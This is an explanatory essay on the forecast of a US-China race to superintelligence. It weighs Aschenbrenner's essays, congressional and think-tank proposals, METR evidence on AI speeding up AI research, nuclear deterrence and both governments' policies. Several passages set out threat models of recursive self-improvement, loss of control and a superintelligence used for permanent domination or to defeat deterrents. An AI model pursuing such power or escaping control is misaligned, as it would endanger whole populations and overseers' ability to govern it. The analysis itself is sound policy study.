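# An AI Arms Race Between the United States and China: Mobilisation, Supply-Chain Security and the National-Survival Argument

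## What is the arms-race scenario, and where did it come from?

The AI arms-race scenario is a forecast in which the United States and China are competing, or soon will be, to build an AI so capable that whichever country has it first could dominate the other. Both governments would put money, industry and intelligence services into the task, as the United States did for the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project. AI researchers in San Francisco had discussed similar ideas for years, but four texts published between June 2024 and April 2025 brought them to Washington and a wider public. Some of these texts argue that the United States should race and win, while others argue that an open bid for dominance would endanger everybody, including the United States.

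Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies trying to build them make frontier models, which are the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers train these models by running vast amounts of text and other data through specialised chips. Compute is the computing capacity needed to train and run a model. Training produces the model weights, a very long list of learned numbers, and anyone who copies the weights has the model.

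### The chain of reasoning

Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) gave the scenario its best-known form in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays. The scenario starts with the compute developers used for their largest training runs, which had been growing roughly threefold a year. Better algorithms added a similar gain each year by getting the same result from about a third of the chips. Together, these trends would increase the effective compute behind the best models about tenfold a year, or a thousandfold between 2024 and 2027. Aschenbrenner also expected gains from "unhobbling", his term for turning a chatbot that answers questions into an agent that carries out work. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, released four years later, to a smart high-school student, and argued that another jump of that size would bring AGI by about 2027.

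AI research is cognitive work, so an AGI could do it. Using AI to build better AI, which then speeds up the next round, is called recursive self-improvement. Aschenbrenner imagined hundreds of millions of copies doing this research at once and fitting a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. Superintelligence would follow quickly. Its owner would have, in effect, an enormous staff of tireless weapons scientists. A lead of a year or two might then decide the military balance, which is why he treats the race as a matter of national survival.

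Governments that see this coming have to mobilise, on Aschenbrenner's projections, because of how much power training will require. He expected the largest training site to need about one gigawatt in 2026, the output of a large nuclear reactor, and a hundred gigawatts by 2030, more than a fifth of American electricity production. Governments also secure their laboratories against theft. *Situational Awareness* describes a model as "just a large file of numbers on a server", so a rival that steals the file gets the model without having to develop it.

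Most of these steps are claims about technology, and they depend on one another. If extra compute stops producing gains, or if automated researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish, superintelligence and its military consequences will come late or not at all. But governments act on what they believe, so two states could arm against each other over a superintelligence that never arrives. Kannegieter (2024) raised this danger in *AI Timelines and National Security*, an early critique, warning that leaders who think the contest is existential and will be decided within a few years could rationalise almost anything to win. Kannegieter's precedents were the red scares and the domino theory, the fear that one country after another would fall to communism, which helped lead the United States into Vietnam.

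### What would make it an arms race

In an arms race, each state builds weapons because the other is building them. Each sees the other's gains as a threat to its own safety, even if it would have been content for neither to have the weapon. Commercial rivalry in technology is common and mostly harmless. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google looked far behind, but a year and a half later it was a serious competitor again. The two companies were competing for customers, and the loser stood to lose revenue.

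In such a race, one would expect researchers to stop publishing, the state to direct the work or fund it on its own terms, and plans to change with news of what the rival has done, regardless of what customers want. Work on the atomic bomb changed in this way in about two years. In 1939 and 1940, the physicist Leo Szilard begged colleagues not to publish their results on nuclear fission, because German scientists would read them, but most refused. *Situational Awareness* recounts in its chapter *The Project* that Enrico Fermi waited months for his first government grant, which was $6,000. By December 1941, the United States had launched a full-scale effort, and fission research had become secret, as Szilard had wanted.

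Heavy spending on AI by American technology companies cannot by itself establish that an arms race is under way. *Situational Awareness*'s chapter *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* uses historical comparisons to show that huge investment in AI is feasible, but the same comparisons show that the size of a build-out reveals little about its purpose. During a commercial boom between 1841 and 1850, private investors put a total of about 40% of Britain's GDP into British railways. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, both contests with a foreign power, each reached only 0.4% of American GDP in their peak years. AI is especially hard to classify because one data centre can serve both a bank and a defence ministry.

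### The founding texts

Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on the team studying how to control AI systems smarter than people until the company dismissed him in April 2024. By his account, which The New Atlantis relays in *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he was dismissed for asking outside experts to comment on a safety document, which OpenAI regarded as a leak. In the essays, published two months after his dismissal, he proposed that the United States secure its AI laboratories against espionage, build the large computing clusters at home or in allied democracies, and bring the work under a government-led project to keep a healthy lead over China.

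Aschenbrenner was predicting a race with China more than reporting one. He wrote in the introduction to *Situational Awareness* that "the AGI race has begun", but his evidence there was about American companies scrambling for chips and power contracts. He wrote that the Chinese Communist Party "probably isn't fully AGI-pilled yet", meaning that its leaders did not yet take AGI fully seriously. He expected them to do so as the technology improved, and thought it prudent to plan for a full Chinese effort.

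Aschenbrenner also invested on the basis of his thesis, launching a fund alongside the essays. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy...*, put it at $1.5 billion in October 2025. According to Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, it grew to $45 billion, much of it in makers of memory chips and owners of data centres, and he borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital. In July 2026 those shares fell sharply, the banks demanded more collateral, and he sold most of the public portfolio to the hedge fund Citadel at a discount, which left about $10 billion. The fund lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to September, as Hedgeweek reported in *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*. Its largest private holding had been Anthropic, and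 the wedding in Roytburg's title was Aschenbrenner's to Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive. Anybody who believed the essays would be inclined to invest this way, so the holdings are no sign of bad faith, but Aschenbrenner stands to gain when governments and companies take his advice and buy more chips and data centres.

The idea gained official standing on 19 November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its *2024 Report to Congress*. The first of the report's 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress set up the Commission in 2000 to monitor how trade with China affects national security, so its job is to look for threats from China, and it has no power to make policy. All 12 members, from both parties, approved the report. They asked for multiyear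 contracting authority, with funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also asked for the goods that AI needs to receive a "DX rating", the top military priority, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. The report uses an unusually demanding definition of AGI, systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence.

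Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that the programme would work through contracts with AI companies, as he said the Manhattan and Apollo programmes had done with industry. Asked about the danger of losing control of such a system, he agreed that there were risks but said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese. He said he had told his fellow commissioners to assume that China might surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it had pulled ahead. That argument would apply just as well if China had no such programme, though it may be sensible advice about uncertainty. A year later the Commission was asking Congress for a large initiative in quantum technology, with AI alongside it, as Breaking Defense reported in *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative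 to beat China* (2025).

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) accepted most of the national-survival argument but drew a different lesson from it. They agreed that superintelligence is "inescapably a matter of national security" and that a state with sole possession of it could have others at its mercy. They argued that rivals would therefore try to stop any state from gaining that position, and that a crash programme to win outright was the course most likely to invite attack. They proposed a strategy in three parts: deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage any bid for AI dominance; measures to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states; and investment in national strength, including domestic chip factories. Dan Hendrycks directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety and has advised Elon Musk's company xAI. Eric Schmidt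 is a former chief executive of Google who invests in AI and defence companies. Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI at the time, which sold data and services to AI developers and the Pentagon. All three have an interest in the outcome, though their businesses would more obviously profit from an unrestrained race than from the restraint they recommend.

A month later Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers behind Gladstone AI, a company that advises the American government on the dangers of AI, published *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), the most operational of the four. They had spent a year studying how a national project might work and had interviewed more than 100 specialists, from laboratory researchers to former special-forces operators. The paper proposes that the United States start work at once on highly secure facilities for superintelligence research, tied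 to counterintelligence work against rival projects, whether or not a full national project follows. It argues that the leading American laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", and that the United States therefore has no lead to lose until they are secured. Much of the support for this comes from unnamed interviewees, and the brothers blacked out parts of the text. The interviewees were well placed to know, so their testimony deserves some weight, but outsiders cannot check it.

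Aschenbrenner had expected China to start taking superintelligence seriously, but the Harrises wrote that "the race to superintelligence is already on". They pointed to Chinese infrastructure plans worth around a quarter of a trillion dollars, adjusted for purchasing power, which they said "could be viewed as" the first move in a national strategy. They also cited Aschenbrenner and the Commission as evidence of growing calls for government involvement. The four texts are not fully independent, since they share some sources and contacts, and each treats the Manhattan Project as a model or a warning.

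### How the forecasts have fared

As of December 2026, the technical forecasts have done well. The best models work as agents, alone or in teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by the evaluation group METR (2026), reported that public models now succeed half the time on tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, up from about one hour in March 2025. Aschenbrenner had said that by 2025 or 2026 AI would outpace many college graduates and beat people with doctorates at raw problem-solving. He also expected GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions, to be solved within "the next generation or two" of models. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has scored 94.3% on it. Dubach also credits Aschenbrenner with seeing before most of the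 industry that electric power, more than chips, would hold back construction.

Kannegieter's technical objections have aged badly by comparison. He wrote in August 2024 that language models could not reason, and noted that GPT-4 failed at five-digit arithmetic. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that OpenAI had published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in September 2026, and that its AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. Kannegieter's warning about what leaders might do if they believe they are in an existential race does not depend on his technical objections, and if anything it matters more when the technology is moving quickly.

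The loop in which AI speeds up AI research has partly formed. In February 2025, the Harrises' contacts told them that AI wrote as much as half of their laboratory's code, and expected three quarters by the end of that year. At Anthropic the share passed 90% in September 2026, according to a company filing that Infobae described in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). But writing code is only part of research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That growth is fast, but the level is still well short of the automated research workforce in Aschenbrenner's chain.

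His forecasts about governments are harder to score. He predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months of June 2024, but neither side would announce a successful theft. He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027. He also expected the leading laboratories to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a government project that would be under way by 2028 at the latest. The laboratories remain separate companies in hard competition, and Anthropic has just sold shares to the public.

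## Why would falling behind be a matter of national survival?

The claim that losing an AI race could cost a country its independence depends on a chain of premises. Its central concept comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for "complete world domination". Mateusz, who quotes that definition in a critique of racing written at the research group Convergence Analysis, observes that advocates seldom use the term but usually mean much the same thing. The argument runs as follows:

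1. Superintelligence is near, meaning years away and not many decades.
2. A short lead grows through recursive self-improvement.
3. The leader can turn its lead into military power, perhaps enough to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent.
4. The winner can make its advantage permanent.
5. The rival, if it won, would use the advantage to dominate.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. If an official gave each premise a 70% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were true, the chance that all five were true would be about 17%. An advocate could accept that figure and still want to act, since no government would ignore a one-in-six chance of losing its independence.

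### The Gulf War comparison

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner bases the military part of the case on the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, at least as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, and ample time to dig in. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 292 soldiers and 31 tanks. Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years in guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, sensors and tank sights.

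Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten years of progress per calendar year, a lead of two or three years becomes a gap of 20 to 30 years in weapons, the same as in the Gulf War. But at that rate a six-month lead becomes a gap of about five years, and states routinely live with gaps of that size. He still thinks a lead of months could be decisive if AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it in that time.

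Aschenbrenner also fears what a dictator would do at home. Some past dictatorships ended when soldiers mutinied or crowds filled the streets. A ruler with superintelligence could have robotic police that never refuse an order, and AI systems that watch every citizen for dissent and detect lies almost perfectly. Aschenbrenner concludes that such a regime might never fall. He writes that he doesn't know what the right values are, and that he therefore wants to preserve societies in which people can find and correct their mistakes. His argument doesn't depend on American values being superior.

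### Is superintelligence near?

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI experts gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecasts have since shortened, and many experts now expect AGI within a decade. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

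Sceptics object that the fastest progress has come where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, which developers have targeted for that reason. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, a task that calls for judgement, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, cited OpenAI's own figures showing that its agents finished 46% of multi-hour research tasks unaided but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models.

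Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, made this objection most forcefully. He compared the task lengths that forecasters extrapolate from benchmarks with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. One answer to Naam is that Anthropic, which has published much less of this kind of data, may be well ahead of both companies. Another is that some of the recorded tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, though from a lower level.

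The exact date matters much less to the survival argument than to the claim that a country must race now. Defence ministries buy submarines and missiles to last for decades, so even 2047 falls within the service life of weapons now on order.

### Does a short lead grow?

A model's time horizon, as METR defines it, is the length of task that the model completes half the time. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure and found that time horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the doubling time was about 3.6 months.

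That rate determines how large an advantage a lead gives. If horizons double every D months, a developer that is L months ahead has models that handle tasks 2^(L/D) times as long. At the newer doubling time of 3.6 months, a six-month lead gives a factor of about 3.2, compared with only 1.8 at the older doubling time of seven months. If the leader's best model can manage a 27-hour task, a follower six months behind has one that can manage about eight and a half hours. This is a large commercial advantage, but a model that can work three times as long unaided doesn't triple its owner's military power or provide any particular weapon.

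The factor of 3.2 should be interpreted with some care, even as a measure of AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that equal multiples of task length are not equal steps in difficulty. Going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

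More importantly, the calculation does not show a lead growing. If both sides improve at the same rate, the follower stays six months behind and the ratio stays at 3.2. The survival argument depends on the lead growing, which happens only if the leader speeds up and the follower does not. Suppose AI doubles the leader's pace of research while the follower's pace stays the same. After a year, the leader has made two years of progress at the old pace, so its lead has grown from six months to 18, and the ratio in task length has risen from 3.2 to 32.

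There is now evidence for the first half of the argument. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Including other developers' models lowered one of its central estimates from 1.9 to 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take part of the conclusion on trust. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers", as one would expect of a company protecting a lead.

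Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, meaning that it did most of a task from high-level instructions while a person supervised. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from a month of internal records and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then studied how staff did each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude graded the degree of automation. It graded none of the work as fully autonomous. Because a company's product was grading its own contribution, the result is weak evidence for the level of automation, but the steep rise since February is harder to dismiss. The figure measures who does the work, and a laboratory could automate a quarter of its tasks without moving a quarter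 faster.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that readers of METR's assessment tend to conflate: that AI will soon automate AI research, and that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. He breaks the loop into three stages: better models supply more research labour, more labour raises the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed. The second is less certain, because extra labour helps less and less when researchers have too few chips to test new ideas. A doubling of pace without hitting that limit rules out the most pessimistic views, but the limit could still appear later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the same evidence more boldly, stressing that METR found no clear bottleneck and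 saying that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

Even on his reading, the second half of the mechanism, in which the leader pulls away, has not been shown. A follower has AI too, and if it is six months behind, it gets each increase in research speed six months later. OpenAI also reports that agents are speeding up its researchers. For one side to pull away, either the loop must accelerate so sharply that a six-month delay leaves the follower ever further behind, or the leader must deny its rival the chips and models needed to run the loop. The first is possible on current evidence, but nobody has yet observed it.

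### Would superintelligence defeat a nuclear deterrent?

Unlike Iraq in 1991, China and the United States have nuclear weapons, which they keep so that a conventional defeat would not lead to conquest. Aschenbrenner acknowledges this but argues that superintelligence would overcome nuclear deterrence. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines and the mobile launchers that deterrence relies on. Swarms of tiny drones could disable nuclear forces before their owner noticed. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

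The political scientist James Fearon disputes all of this in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Before 1945, size and strength mattered in a conflict between great powers, but nuclear weapons allow a state to destroy an enemy's cities without first beating its army. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a minuscule economy, but its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares a nuclear crisis to an auction in which states bid by taking risks, and a weaker state can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the prize. He argues that extraordinary economic growth from AI would not change this.

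To escape this condition, a state would need either a first strike that leaves the enemy nothing to retaliate with or a nearly perfect defence. Such a strike would have to find and destroy submarines, launchers, bombers and hidden stores at the same time. Thousands of steps must go right, and nobody can rehearse the operation against the real target. If the attacker must destroy 100 targets and has an independent 99% chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all of them is about 37% (0.99^100). If AI raised the chance for each target to 99.9%, the chance of destroying all of them would rise to about 90%, leaving a one-in-ten chance of losing at least one city.

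The defender can also respond. Fearon lists decoys, random movement, and cutting command systems off from any outside network. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, he notes, they could move to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, out of reach of the forces that hunt them. Missile defence faces worse problems, because an attacker can add decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably, or use a weapon other than a missile. Russia has developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because the United States withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences. A country without advanced AI could use many of these countermeasures.

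One reply is that Fearon judges superintelligence by what people can now imagine. Aschenbrenner expects its most important weapons to come from entirely new ideas. Rendall and colleagues point out that a threat can be likely even if it is hard to imagine, and they repeat a comparison with gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them. Fearon anticipated this reply. He argues that if we assume AI could have any power that physics allows, no policy can protect against it, and the logical response would be to destroy all such research everywhere. Racing would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such powers.

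Time is a more serious problem for his case. Decoys, new communications and relocated submarines take years to put in place, and a defender who learns of a breakthrough too late may not have that long. Fearon allows that an AI able to disable an enemy's military networks while keeping its own side's secure could greatly strengthen conventional operations for a while. But the attacker also needs time to build sensors, drones and interceptors and train forces to use them, and factories and ministries move more slowly than software. Robot factories might shorten that delay, but they would take time to build too.

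On balance, Fearon's argument is the stronger one for states with large, well-hidden arsenals and for leads of months or a couple of years. It does not apply to most countries, because they have no nuclear weapons. It also does not cover everything a nuclear power cares about. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help China seize territory in some circumstances, for example at the opening of an attack on Taiwan. Losing Taiwan to China would be a grave defeat for the United States, but it would not threaten American survival. Even if Fearon is right, a state that wrongly believed its deterrent was about to fail might be tempted to launch a preventive attack.

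### What would the winner do next?

A regime could use superintelligence to secure permanent power over its own people, as Aschenbrenner fears, and still face a foreign rival that catches up a year later. To dominate that rival permanently, the regime would have to stop it from ever building superintelligence.

Rendall and colleagues report that several analysts think spying could make any lead short-lived. Aschenbrenner expects China to steal the key algorithms unless laboratories tighten security. This conflicts with his case for racing, because as long as theft is easy, an American victory would not last and racing ahead would mostly supply China. He proposes securing the laboratories first, which would answer much of this objection if it worked. China would also need chips to run whatever it stole, and the United States might have moved further ahead by then. But even without theft, a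 rival can learn that something is possible and therefore where to invest.

In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern Branwen asks what would happen if the United States reached AGI a year or two before China, and China's leaders responded by declaring a national emergency and starting their own crash programme. The United States could attack the Chinese programme with hackers or air strikes. It could license the technology to China in the hope of buying it off. Or it could do little and enjoy a year of 10% growth until the Chinese systems arrived. Branwen doubts that a government would carry out the drastic options, and he thinks the mild ones leave the rival free to catch up. Asking the AI for a plan would not help if the government had already refused every workable one.

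Branwen draws a parallel with the atomic bomb, on which the United States had a monopoly from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking the Soviet Union during that period, which Branwen concedes might in theory have preserved American supremacy. The United States did not attack, and soon faced a nuclear-armed enemy. The survival argument rests on permanent dominance, which a temporary lead does not provide, even though an advocate of racing can fairly say that four years of monopoly were worth having and that superintelligence would offer its owner far more options than a few dozen bombs did.

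Some advocates have described what winning would look like. Aschenbrenner wants an alliance of democracies to use its lead to impose safety rules on all other countries and offer them the peaceful benefits of AI in return, as in the bargain over nuclear technology after the Second World War. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out a similar plan in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay Mateusz discusses. A coalition of democracies would gain clear military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. Both plans answer Branwen's question, but the nuclear bargain did more to limit the number of new nuclear states than to disarm the existing ones. The Soviet Union kept its arsenal and China built one. If the same happened with AI, China would also be an AI superpower, which is roughly the outcome that racing is supposed to prevent.

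Mateusz adds that overwhelming strength often fails to produce control. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but failed in each to secure the government it wanted. Saddam Hussein also stayed in power for twelve years after his army's defeat in the Gulf War. These cases show how hard it is to govern a hostile country without losing more lives and money than the occupier will accept. They are weaker evidence about a winner that only wanted to disarm its rival and keep it disarmed, or one that did not care how many people it killed.

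### The view from Beijing

Aschenbrenner admits in *Situational Awareness* that he does not know what China's leaders would do with superintelligence, and that they might leave other countries alone, but he thinks it reckless to count on this. He cites the mass detention of Uyghurs, the crushing of Hong Kong's freedoms, the censorship of private messages and the threats against Taiwan. This record is good evidence of how the Communist Party treats people it controls or claims as its own, but weaker evidence of a plan to rule the United States. A government could reasonably reply that when the stakes are this high, it should plan around what a rival could do, because intentions change.

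A Chinese strategist can make the same reply. The premises about technology, military power and permanence do not mention any country, so they apply to an American lead as much as to a Chinese one. The published record looks alarming from Beijing. A widely read American essay proposes that the United States acquire a technology that its author says could disarm a nuclear power without significant casualties, and then use its lead to enforce rules on the world. A commission of the US Congress has recommended a crash programme to acquire the technology first. Rendall and colleagues record that President Trump has written, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

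If the survival argument is sound for Washington, it is also sound for Beijing. Americans may answer that their country is a democracy and would use its power with more restraint, and its decision not to use its atomic monopoly to conquer the Soviet Union is some evidence for this. But Chinese planners could not rely on American restraint, just as American planners could not rely on a Chinese promise. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which each state arms for its own safety and makes the other less safe. Each government that acts on the survival argument therefore confirms the other's fears.

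### From "it matters" to "we must race"

Someone could accept that superintelligence bears on national survival and still oppose a race. Mateusz identifies four separate claims between that view and support for a race: that an AI conferring a decisive strategic advantage is possible in principle, that it would be good for the United States to have it, that the United States can build it soon enough to justify the investment, and that racing remains the best choice after allowing for how rivals will react. Mateusz complains that people usually debate only the last claim and take the others for granted.

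Reactions matter because a race can leave both countries worse off, even if one finishes ahead. China might start a programme it would not otherwise have started, or try to sabotage the American one. Either side might also cut corners and lose control of what it builds, in which case winning the race would itself threaten national survival. If the advantage is large but not decisive, the likely result is a second Cold War in which both sides have better weapons.

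The argument for racing also has to show that racing is better than the alternatives. If Fearon is right about deterrence, a country can protect itself against conquest by hiding its submarines better and isolating its command systems. This would cost a small fraction of what a national AI programme costs and would not alarm other countries much. These measures would not protect the country's economy or its allies, so they don't justify neglecting AI, but they do weaken the claim that falling behind threatens national survival.

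Aschenbrenner rejects an international agreement as an alternative to racing. He argues that either side could break out of a treaty and reach superintelligence within months, and that each side's fear that the other was about to do so would be enough to wreck the agreement. The case for racing also depends heavily on his assumption that China will mount a full effort whatever the United States does. If that assumption is wrong, an American crash programme could provoke the Chinese effort it was meant to counter.

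## Are the United States and China really racing to superintelligence?

Both governments want to lead the world in AI and say so. A country can want this for exports, productivity or better weapons without believing in superintelligence. The arms-race scenario requires a government that believes in superintelligence, wants to have it first, and would use it to dominate the other side. Speeches, spending and company plans are evidence of whether either government fits that description, but they often conflict.

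### What the United States wants

The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. The plan's goal is for the United States to have the world's largest AI ecosystem, which would let it set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. Most of the plan concerns looser regulation, faster construction of data centres and exports of American technology. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the plan as a call to examine and remove "onerous regulations" that hold back American leadership. Nearly all of the plan would make sense even if AI were to matter only about as much as the internet.

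Later orders used the same language. In *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump said that America was in a race for "global technology dominance" in AI, and compared the urgency of the effort to that of the Manhattan Project. The mission itself is a Department of Energy platform for using AI in scientific research. That December, in *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), he wrote that leadership in AI would promote "dominance across many domains". An order published in June (Federal Register, 2026) added the goal of protecting American AI from theft by adversaries.

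Officials have been blunter in person. Quaggin (2026), in *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest*, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the "biggest risk" in AI was China getting ahead. Two days after Bessent spoke, Senator Jim Banks described the contest as a "moral race", and Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called the United States a superhero and China a supervillain.

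In September 2026, Trump rejected calls to slow AI development. Amodei had just called for a slowdown so that safety work could catch up, with public support from Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman. ChinaTechNews's *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026) reports that a day later, on a trip to Ireland, Trump blamed such warnings on "negative forces" and said that "whoever wins AI wins". On 26 September, after a three-day summit with Xi Jinping in Washington, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". According to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), he compared fears about AI to hoaxes and said he would rather not cooperate with China, because "we're leading by a lot".

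These remarks fit a contest for primacy better than they fit the survival argument. The case for racing to superintelligence and the warnings about losing control of it both assume that AI will soon become far more capable than people. A president who dismisses the warnings by saying these things "won't happen" may not share that assumption, and may just want his country to stay ahead in an important industry. He could still speed up the development of superintelligence without believing in it.

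The American government now routinely uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Trump told the United Nations that American documents would adopt the phrase in place of "artificial intelligence" (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*), and he signed an order to that effect a week later. He had also polled his social-media followers, who preferred "super intelligence" to "superior intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the new term covers whatever American law already defines as AI. The order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a better definition. When the Commerce Department wrote of "super intelligence" in documents of November 2026, it was therefore using the required term for AI, not declaring a national goal of superintelligence. Beijing seems to have taken the change calmly. Its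 foreign ministry said that it "respects the U.S. formulation" (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'*).

Some American actions are hard to reconcile with a race for survival. The government has licensed sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that it has not consistently adopted a racing posture. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic, a leading American developer, a "supply-chain risk", as the Chinese commentator Zhou Li (周力, 2026) notes in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*. The two governments agreed to set up a formal dialogue on AI on the same day that Trump ruled out brakes, according to *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen in November and said the next day that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails".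 Bessent added that both sides wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions, according to the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*.

Rivals in an arms race sometimes talk and trade. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over missiles for decades while building more of them, and an administration might sell chips to earn money or to keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers. But a government that believed a lead of months would decide the nation's survival would be foolish to sell its rival chips that would help it catch up.

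The clearest statements that superintelligence is a goal come from American companies. OpenAI and Meta have both said they are trying to build it. In an August 2026 essay quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". If there is an American race to superintelligence, private companies are running it for their own reasons. The government encourages them, but its declared aim is broader and vaguer.

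### What China wants

China's ambition to lead in AI is older than the American essays about superintelligence. In 2017 its cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. China's more recent policy is mostly about using AI. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set out to spread AI through industry, consumption, public services and government, and targeted 70% penetration for new smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Officials could meet those targets with models that already exist. State money has gone largely to chips, infrastructure and applications.

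Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the pattern to both constraints on Chinese industry and Beijing's priorities, which together have developers competing "along other axes of progress". The constraints matter for judging intentions, because a country may concentrate on applications when it lacks the chips for a larger effort, and might change course if the shortage eased.

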